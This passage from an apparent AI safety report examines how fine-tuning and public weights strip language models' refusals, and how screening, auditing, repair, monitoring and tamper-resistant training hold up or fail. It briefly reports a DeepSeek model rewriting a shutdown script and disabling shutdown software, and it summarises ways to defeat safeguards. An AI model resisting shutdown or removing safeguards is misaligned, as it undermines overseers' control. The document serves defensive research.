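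Providers can also change the training itself, for instance by mixing in examples of refusals or by limiting how far the weights may move. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, compared several such methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained it to label the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up between none and a fifth of the 1,000 training examples, and averaged the results:

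| Method | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.54% | 92.39% |
| Lisa (alternates between the task and safety examples) | 1.70% | 74.17% |
| STAR-DSS (adjusts the safety signal within each answer) | 1.52% | 85.48% |
| BDS (filters or scores the training data) | 1.68% | 91.79% |

BDS performs best here, since it removes most of the unsafe answers and lowers accuracy by less than one point. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere. On a Mistral model in the same comparison, BDS left 8.6% of answers unsafe. STAR-DSS reduced accuracy by almost nothing when Zhang, He and colleagues tested it on an older Llama model and SQL data, though it needed nearly two and a half extra hours of computing. Each team was also promoting its own method.

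Even without a defence, the two teams got very different results. Llama models of the same size, fine-tuned on harmless data mixed with 100 harmful examples, gave unsafe answers 11.4% of the time in one team's test and 96.7% in the other's. The teams used different training settings, test requests and judges, so a provider would have to measure these defences on its own service before citing them in a safety case.

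Such constraints also require the provider to control the training procedure. On Google's service, the customer chooses the number of passes through the data, the number of added parameters and a learning rate multiplier, so Google can still change the rest. Thinking Machines' Tinker lets customers supply their own loss function, so a safeguard that adds a term to the loss would restrict the control that the service sells.

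### Testing the tuned model

A provider can test each variant before letting the customer use it. Microsoft does so automatically within the fine-tuning job and refuses to deploy a variant that produces too much harmful content. The test covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, but not help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the kinds of harm that safety cases for capable models usually address. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

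Tests with ordinary harmful requests can miss a dangerous variant when the customer is hostile, because the variant may refuse those requests and comply only when its owner asks in a particular way. In one experiment by Zhang, He and colleagues, a Llama variant answered 12.4% of harmful requests in a plain test and 92.7% when the testers knew what to add to the requests.

Egler and colleagues built an auditor, an AI agent that can read the training data, query both the original model and the fine-tuned variant, and design tests for each case. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight hostile and five harmless variants of three OpenAI models, repeating each audit 20 times. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless variants, the auditor flagged 56.2% of audits of hostile ones. This detection rate was 19.4% when the auditor had access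 only to a standard set of harmful requests, and 23.1% when it had access only to the training data.

This is a large improvement on screening, which had caught none of the eight. The false-alarm rate is based on only 100 audits of five harmless models, so it could be very different on a real service with more varied customers. Adding tools did not always help. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the full set caught only 6.2% of hostile variants, while a smaller set caught 45.3%. Some of the false alarms may have been partly right, because harmless training can introduce real weaknesses. Egler and colleagues ran the auditor on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse parts of the work. A current model might well do better.

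Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs a year and ten are hostile. The auditor would raise about 106 alarms, fewer than six of them for hostile jobs. A small team could review that many, so the false alarms are tolerable. The misses matter more, because about four hostile variants would go into service. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a customer who could try three times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one variant through. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since the auditor finds some methods more easily than others. Testing is much more useful if a customer loses its account after a failed audit and an identity check makes a new one hard to get.

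Chance also affects individual test results. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with only the random starting conditions changed, the share of harmful requests answered differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs counted as weakened and others did not. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned models, raises the same problem of how to compare two models' safety when small changes in training or sampling can alter the scores. A provider therefore has to test the variant it will serve, because a good safety result for another customer's variant is weak evidence even when both were trained on the same data.

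The number of model versions to test grows quickly. Google's service can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, and it gives each one its own address for requests. If the provider tests only the final version, the customer may be using an earlier one that nobody has tested.

### Repairing the tuned model

Repairing a damaged model can take very little data and computing time. Zhang, He and colleagues trained damaged models for ten passes on a single example of a refusal, which an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates. The Llama model that had answered 95.5% of harmful requests went back to answering none. For GPT-4.1, where OpenAI's service required at least ten examples, the rate fell from 12.4% to zero, and the score on the customer's task fell only from 100 to 99.8. The repair took a minute or two of computing time.

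Tests by a rival team were less flattering. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that the one-example repair left an average of 4.14% unsafe answers on their Llama model, down from 11.54%, and 15.1% on a Mistral model, down from 49.4%. Their own method, SLDR, left 0.08% on the Llama model with almost no loss of accuracy. It works in three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, the provider strengthens and weakens each layer of the original model in turn to find the two layers with the strongest opposite effects on refusal.
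2. After fine-tuning, it trains a small add-on for those two layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers.
3. In use, it compares each request with known harmful and harmless ones, and switches the add-on on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones.

SLDR preserves accuracy because its last step sends ordinary requests to the customer's variant unchanged. That step also makes the repair depend partly on a classifier. If the comparison misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the damaged model answers it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the share of unsafe answers stayed near zero even when 90% of the training data was harmful. Whether the method would work on a much larger model is unknown.

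Many repair tools are designed for customers who choose to use them. Seth and colleagues built their library, SafeTune, for people about to deploy a model they have tuned themselves. They reason that whoever did the tuning is usually best placed to measure and fix the damage. They count more than thirty repair methods, most of which their inventors tested on their own damaged models with their own judges. They also warn that a higher refusal rate does not prove a model is safe, because indiscriminate refusals also raise the rate.

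*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) is meant for a similar user, an organisation that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model and wants to make it safer. Its patch, which needs no training, recovered about 55% of the average loss across safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusals and general ability on variants of a small Llama model, and about 36% on variants of a small Qwen model. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch is robust against someone who adapts to it.

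A hostile customer would not run these tools, but the provider of a hosted service can run a repair after every job and serve only the repaired variant. That makes repair a real defence, and a better one than it could be for a downloaded model. The repair has to come after all training, however, and Google's service supports continuous tuning, in which a customer trains an existing variant further. The provider would have to repair the variant again after each round and then test it.

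Defending only one stage of the fine-tuning lifecycle seems insufficient. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences designed for one stage against attacks from other stages and found that they rarely worked. A provider that only repairs, or only screens, is probably still exposed to attacks at other stages.

### Watching the model in use

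The provider can still read a fine-tuned model's traffic, unless it has granted an exemption from monitoring. OpenAI may delay an answer to a suspected violator while it runs more checks, and withhold the answer if the checks fail. It may also block a user, or cut off an organisation after repeated violations.

OpenAI uses identifiers that the customer attaches to each request to block individual users, and it asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Google introduced similar labels in November 2026 so that companies reselling its models can trace a violation to one person. These systems work well when an honest customer has a dishonest user, but a hostile customer can invent as many users as it likes, so the provider has to act against the whole account.

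None of this depends on the variant refusing anything, so this part of the original safeguards survives best. But the numbers from the original red-team test do not apply to the variant. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, whichever model wrote them. With the original Llama 3.1 model, which answered 0.7% of harmful requests, about one harmful request in 2,900 would produce a harmful answer that reached the user. With the worst LoRA variant, which answered 59%, it would be about one in 34, or roughly 84 times as often, even though the classifier's miss rate is the same.

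The classifier may also work less well after fine-tuning, because the tuned model can write in a style, format or specialist vocabulary that was rare in the classifier's training data. Details that seem unimportant on the original model can also matter a lot after tuning. Cao and colleagues used probes at two places in the text, at the end of the request and just before the answer. Before fine-tuning, both were almost perfect, so testing only the original model would have given no reason to prefer one to the other. Among variants with weakened refusals, the probe at the end of the request missed at most 3% of harmful requests, while the one just before the answer missed a median of 39%.

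The probe at the end of the request is a promising monitor because a provider could train it once and use it on every customer's variant. So far the evidence covers only variants trained on harmless data, and the probes already performed worse on requests from sources outside their training data. Cao and colleagues did not test the probe against customers trying to defeat it.

### What the provider can still argue

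The provider can still see traffic and withdraw any fine-tuned variant. But its evidence about refusals comes from a different set of weights, so the claim that safeguards stay in place (C3) fails for refusals, and the conditional claim (C2) no longer describes the service.

To repair the argument, the provider could measure refusals in each variant, but this is expensive and the repeated runs show that the results are uncertain. It is simpler to assume that the model never refuses. The red team would get a variant trained to comply with every request and would measure how long the classifiers, monitoring and bans delay the team. If the resulting risk is below the threshold, the provider does not need to know how much refusal any customer has removed. It still has to show that the classifiers can detect harmful content in tuned models' outputs, and that tuning has not made the model better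 at the harmful task.

The second condition is serious because customers fine-tune models to improve them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* mentions that training GPT-4o on expert demonstrations produced the best score at the time on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

The large American providers mostly keep fine-tuning away from their strongest models, so the variants their customers make start from something weaker.

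OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service altogether. Besides the restrictions on new and inactive customers, the last remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with all fine-tuned versions of them. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement.

Google, by contrast, is expanding access to fine-tuning, though for its smaller models. On 20 November 2026 it made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Its November announcements for the more capable Gemini 4 models list their features at length but do not mention fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer needs only a cloud project and a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500. Zhang, He and colleagues removed nearly all refusals with only 100 examples, so a data limit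 low enough to stop a hostile customer would also shut out honest ones. An automatic evaluation after training is optional and measures qualities such as fluency.

Fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model, became generally available through Amazon Bedrock in November 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Haiku among the models customers can tune. Anthropic does not appear to offer fine-tuning for its current leading models. For example, Google's notice that it had begun selling access to Claude Fable 5.2 mentions a faster mode but no tuning.

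A provider can make its safety argument easier by allowing fine-tuning only on a model without dangerous capabilities. It may then be able to make an inability argument, and if so, the loss of refusals matters much less. The provider would still have to test the model after fine-tuning, as any inability argument requires.

Strong open models are a different case because their weights are public. In February 2026, Amazon extended its reinforcement fine-tuning to Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). In this method, the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of a set of correct ones. Amazon can screen, test and monitor these jobs like any others, but a customer who expects to fail the checks can download the model and train it elsewhere.

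## What still holds when customers have the weights?

Someone who downloads a model gets none of the safeguards on the provider's servers, and can remove the refusal training that comes with the weights. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

### Faults found after a release

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use the model during that time. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence,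 which puts no limits on what people may do with a model.

About a month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had already ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

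If this had been a hosted model, the provider could have patched it for every user at once. Z.ai can still repair its own service and its next release, but people who already have the August weights keep the weak safeguards. Taking down the original download page would achieve little, since copies spread quickly after a release, as the European think tank CFG points out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

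### With and without the provider's guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the best recent measurement of what a provider's guardrails contribute. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without the additional guardrails.

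The figures given earlier for rewriting a shutdown script, 12% with guardrails and 40% without, come from these tests. Concordia AI advises care with them because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and so might have behaved better or worse than it would in real use. The difference between the two figures is probably more reliable than either alone, provided the model detected the test about equally often in both conditions. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down.

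Concordia AI's jailbreak results matter more for misuse by customers. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Downloading the model without guardrails therefore removes the most protection in that area.

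Losing guardrails is worse when the model is more capable. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. For example, the model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

Testing only the hosted version would have missed all this. The British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the assessment covered the version with its safety training intact and a provider running it. Even in that version, the guardrails did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits.

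Concordia AI's testers used an API, so they could not alter the weights. Their results without guardrails therefore apply to the model as downloaded, with its refusal training still in place. A hostile customer who has the weights can remove the refusal training as well as the guardrails.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much a model's refusals had been holding back. Ideally they would have asked models realistic, dangerous questions and compared the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

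```
effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous knowledge × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability with safeguards removed
             − effective dangerous capability of the original model
```

To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that someone planning an attack would need. To keep refusals from affecting the score, the researchers ignored what the model wrote and recorded which of the four option letters it assigned the highest probability.

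The compliance test used a newly written set of openly harmful questions: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. Another language model judged whether each answer complied or refused.

The main experiment covers five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. To represent a malicious user, the researchers trained each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They trained other copies on either 50 or 1,000 harmless examples, to represent an honest user who weakens the refusals by accident. They also tried a second way to remove the refusals, which needs no training. The largest model was too big for their tools, so they trained a compressed copy of it separately and skipped the second method for that model.

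Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them raised compliance with the harmful requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as high as 95%.

With safeguards intact, most models scored below 0.05 on the combined measure, whatever their size. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied much more often than the others. With safeguards removed, the score rose with size, so the gap between the scores with and without safeguards was wider for larger models. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests after the training, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening gap in Qwen 2.5, a second family of models.

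A developer that tested only the original models would have seen almost no change in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, because refusals masked the larger models' greater knowledge. Anyone who removed the refusals could still get that knowledge.

Fine-tuning that removed the safeguards also lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. This loss offers some protection, but it was smaller in the larger models, and the second method caused almost none.

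### From the proxy to real harm

The combined score is not the probability that someone succeeds in an attack. A model that knows nothing can get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, so if it also complied with every request, its combined score would be 0.25. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 40%, but the largest model's only from 85% to 80%. The uncorrected scores therefore overstate the danger of small models in particular and understate how steeply knowledge grows with model size.

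The multiplication also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless exam questions on the same subject. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score is too high if this is false. A model may answer a multiple-choice question about a virus correctly and still be unable to help a novice troubleshoot a failed experiment. But a multiple-choice test doesn't measure what a current model can do as an agent, such as writing and testing an exploit, so for cyberattacks the score could easily be too low.

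The safety gap and uplift also use different baselines, which is a more basic problem for a safety case. The safety gap compares a model without safeguards to the same model with them, while the baseline for uplift is a world without the model. If people could find any information the model provides through a quick web search, the gap could be large and the uplift close to zero.

Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, tried to compare models with web search. His team put harmful questions to 27 models, had software run the equivalent searches, and graded what each model added. Around a third of the responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. This suggests that the search objection is wrong for some models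 and some questions. However, like Dombrowski and colleagues, Hadley's team graded text, and an attacker needs more than text.

The Llama and Qwen models in the experiment are also old, with fairly simple safeguards, so we can infer little from the results about how dangerous today's models are. The results are still good evidence that ordinary refusal training does not protect a downloaded model.

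### Altered models in circulation

Few people need to repeat the 51-example training, because others have already published the results of similar work. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's refusals. 10a Labs had earlier counted 3,471 original models but left out compressed copies, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth.

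A tag is only the uploader's description, and some of these models may work badly or still refuse. Hadley's team tested two altered models from public repositories, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Two models are a very small sample, but the team asked each question only once and used no jailbreak, which made it easy for a model to refuse.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for people who want to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, and the novices in the misuse safety case have up to $30,000 to spend.

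The platform that hosts the files has some control over them. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still available to anyone who accepted a set of conditions. The uploader claims this version refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. A takedown makes a model harder for newcomers to find, which may put off casual users, but it doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

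The largest models are also too big for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so anyone who wants to use an altered copy will probably have to rent powerful machines or use a copy that someone else runs. Hadley therefore wants companies that rent out computing power to check customers who run altered models at scale. These companies can log traffic and close accounts much as the developer would. But he expects that someone could offer an altered model as a service from a country with lax rules, and anyone with an account could use it.

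The altered models have not yet led to a visible disaster. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no provider log linking the attack to the model. The International AI Safety Report also found that misuse of open weights is difficult to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. These involved at least 11 different tools, but he does not break them down into open and closed models.

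### Weights held under contract

A developer can also let a particular organisation hold the weights without publishing them. A cloud company might run the model for its own customers, or a government agency might run it on a network the developer can't reach. The safety case then depends on who operates the safeguards that would otherwise run on the developer's servers, and whether the developer can check that they do it.

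| Safeguard | Weights with a cloud partner | Weights on a customer's or government's hardware | Public weights under a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Partner can agree not to retrain the model, and to test what its users retrain | Customer can agree to the same, but controls the machines | Anyone can remove them |
| Classifiers | Partner can run them | Customer can run them on its own staff's requests | Only willing users run them |
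| Logs | Partner keeps them and may not share them | Customer keeps them, and secrecy rules may forbid sharing | None, unless a user keeps them |
| Bans | Partner can close accounts | Customer can remove a user; developer can end the contract | None |
| Patches | Partner can install them quickly | Someone may have to install them on site | Users can ignore a new version |
| Recall | Partner deletes its copy, and an auditor can check | Customer deletes its copy, and the developer may have to trust it | Impossible |

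With a cloud partner, a contract can replace most of what the developer gives up. If the partner runs the same classifiers and installs patches as quickly as the developer would, the original red-team results are still good evidence. The contract has to state these requirements explicitly, because a promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards" would not support a claim that someone will correct problems within a month. The developer also needs reports from the partner, because it can't see the traffic itself on a service such as Amazon Bedrock.

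The replacement is much weaker when the danger comes from the organisation that signed the contract. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can watch for a dishonest employee, and has good reason to. But if an organisation's managers decide to misuse the model, they also control the classifier and the logs. The developer can threaten to end the contract or sue, but these threats work only if it can find out about the misuse. If the customer is a government agency, the developer may have no right to inspect a classified site, and little chance of getting its weights back if the agency refuses to return them.

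A contract also binds only the people who sign it, and weights can still leak through a customer's employee, as Mistral's did. Suppose 50 customers hold a model's weights, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. The developer could mark each copy to identify the source of a leak. This would make customers more careful, but a leaked copy would still be public.

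Public licences are weaker still, because the developer doesn't know who has accepted the terms. A licence could forbid using a model for weapons or hacking, and a company with lawyers would probably comply, but someone planning a serious crime has already decided to break more important rules. In a safety case, a use restriction is therefore evidence about honest users rather than the malicious users who are the main concern.

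### Stolen weights

A thief has no contract with the developer and, like anyone who downloads public weights, gets them without the server-side safeguards. But few novices could steal weights from a large developer. The thieves are more likely to be intelligence services or organised criminals, and the misuse safety case does not cover them because its only pathway to harm involves novices with small budgets. A developer would need a separate argument about what such groups could do with the model. If the thieves published the weights, novices would get them too.

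Even a small chance that someone steals and publishes the weights can add more risk than remains with the safeguards in place. In the invented example from the misuse case, uplift was 0.02 successful attacks a year with good safeguards and 0.5 with none. If there is a 5% chance that a thief publishes the weights at the start of the year, expected uplift rises to 0.044, more than double. Preventing the theft would reduce expected uplift more than improving the classifiers until they eliminated the 0.02.

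Companies that store models are targets too. Stokel-Walker mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. Every additional partner or customer that holds the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from.

### What openness gives back

Holding the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Cao and colleagues had to read a model's internal activations to find where its refusals get lost, and in the safety gap experiments the researchers had to alter the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them reach. Public weights thus allow better evidence about a model, though it may arrive too late to prevent that model's release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. Just over three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

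Vonk runs models on his own computer because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. He recognises that this worries safety researchers, since developers can't withdraw the models from attackers either. Hadley is very worried about altered models, but he thinks the future of AI probably depends on open weights. He lists cost, privacy, legal compliance and national control among organisations' reasons for choosing them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

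Defenders can use these models as well. Safeguards against hacking can hinder security staff, whose legitimate requests often look like an attacker's. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports that the security expert Alan Woodward considers unrestricted models effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities, though he thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

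Defenders don't always need public weights. Anthropic gave some defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This gave them a head start on attackers, but only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could take part. Public weights are available to every defender, including small firms and countries that no developer would think to invite, but attackers get them on the same day.

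The head start is also getting shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer could count defensive work in a safety case by estimating how much it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. That estimate would be easiest to justify for software, because a patch can close a hole within days of its discovery, while defences against a new pathogen take far longer to build.

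## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they survive fine-tuning?

Refusal training remains in a model's weights when someone downloads it, but it is easy to remove. If a developer could build in safeguards that are harder to remove, part of claim C3, that the safeguards stay in place, might still hold after a release. This possibility is the best objection to the view that wider access voids safeguard-based arguments.

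Researchers have tried three approaches. Tamper-resistant training alters a finished model so that later training on harmful data makes little progress or ruins the model. Unlearning is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Unlike the repair tools for cooperative customers, all three have to work even when the person fine-tuning the model is trying to defeat them.

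### Making harmful training slower

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, is an early example of tamper-resistant training. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, defined its aim as a number of training steps:

```
t(θ) = the fewest steps of harmful training, starting from weights θ,
       after which the model's harmfulness score exceeds φ

aim: find the weights θ that make t(θ) as large as possible
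```

Here φ is the highest harmfulness score the developer will accept. The defence succeeds if t(θ) is more steps than the attacker can run. The model must also stay useful, and honest users must still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks.

To get such weights, the developer trains the model to reduce a loss with three parts:

```
loss = error on harmless text
       + α × (distance between harmful activations and random noise)
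       − β × (error on harmful text)
```

The first part preserves ordinary ability. The last part has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. The middle part pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards noise. Rosati and colleagues added it because the last part alone left the underlying structure intact, and an attacker could quickly recover the behaviour.

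In tests on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, the harmfulness score started at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on 10,000 harmful examples raised the score to between 0.72 and 0.74 without the defence, but only to 0.12 or 0.13 with it.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which begins with unlearning. This step pushes the model's activations on hazardous biology texts towards random vectors, while further training on other texts is meant to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. TAR then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail. Its developers tested 28 attack settings and claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 training steps.

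### The re-tests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the released RepNoise and TAR models. They mostly used the attacks that the original teams claimed their safeguards could resist, with small details changed. For TAR, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where random guessing gets 25% of answers right.

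| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training data and repeat the attack five times | At two learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 60% in the best run of each of three attacks |
| Use standard training software | The attack succeeded more consistently | The attack was generally more stable and successful |
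| Start training more gently, then reduce the learning rate | Not reported | The attack recovered most of the lost accuracy reliably |
| Put the questions in the model's usual chat format, with no training | Not reported | An older version scored above 45%; a newer one did not |
| Train on data unrelated to the harm | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Training on text the model was meant to remember largely restored accuracy |

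The original results were reproducible, but they came from a favourable part of the range. For TAR, an accuracy above 60% is close to the model's score before the defence was applied. An attacker can reach it by running the same attack a few times, without a new technique.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR had seemed to work. The first few steps of an attack made very large adjustments to the weights, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. Starting with smaller adjustments avoided this. TAR's developers had themselves found that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but LoRA accounted for only two of their 28 attack settings, so it had little effect on the average they reported. An attacker will use whichever setting works, so the average is a poor measure of security.

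The results from fine-tuning on unrelated data are the strongest evidence against unlearning. If a model had lost its knowledge of dangerous biology, training on texts that don't contain that knowledge should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods may hide information without removing it.

TAR also reduced the model's ordinary abilities. The newer version's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

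### Broader tests in 2026

Broader tests since the two failures in 2024 have had similar results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. It ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the best settings, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, defended or not, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1.

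In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained for longer. They classified fifteen defences and tested six of them on four models at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. In each run, the attacker went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 points of the undefended one.

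Zloczower and colleagues think the reason is that every defence assumes a limited attacker. For example, one defence protects the model against small changes to its weights, and another against a short attack simulated in advance. The developer has to choose the defence before release, but the attacker decides afterwards how long to train, and so can change the model more than the developer prepared for.

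There were exceptions. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one model at every checkpoint. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. This is partly what "self-destruction" defences intend. They let harmful training proceed but try to make it wreck the model, because an attacker gains little from a harmful but incompetent model. The results still give no reason to expect a defence that worked on one model to work on another.

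### Leaving hazardous material out

Data filtering has done much better. In the main experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without hazardous biology. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up. It passed any document with fewer than two of the terms.
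2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, judged the rest.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology and no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted acquiring the knowledge throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that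 scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful topics.

Filtered models are still vulnerable when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts given in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

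How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can retrieve the dangerous information, a person can use the same tool without the model. That is a fair point about single facts, but it is less reassuring if the hard part of an attack is combining many papers and applying them to a particular problem, since a model that reads well could help with that.

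### How much it costs to undo filtering

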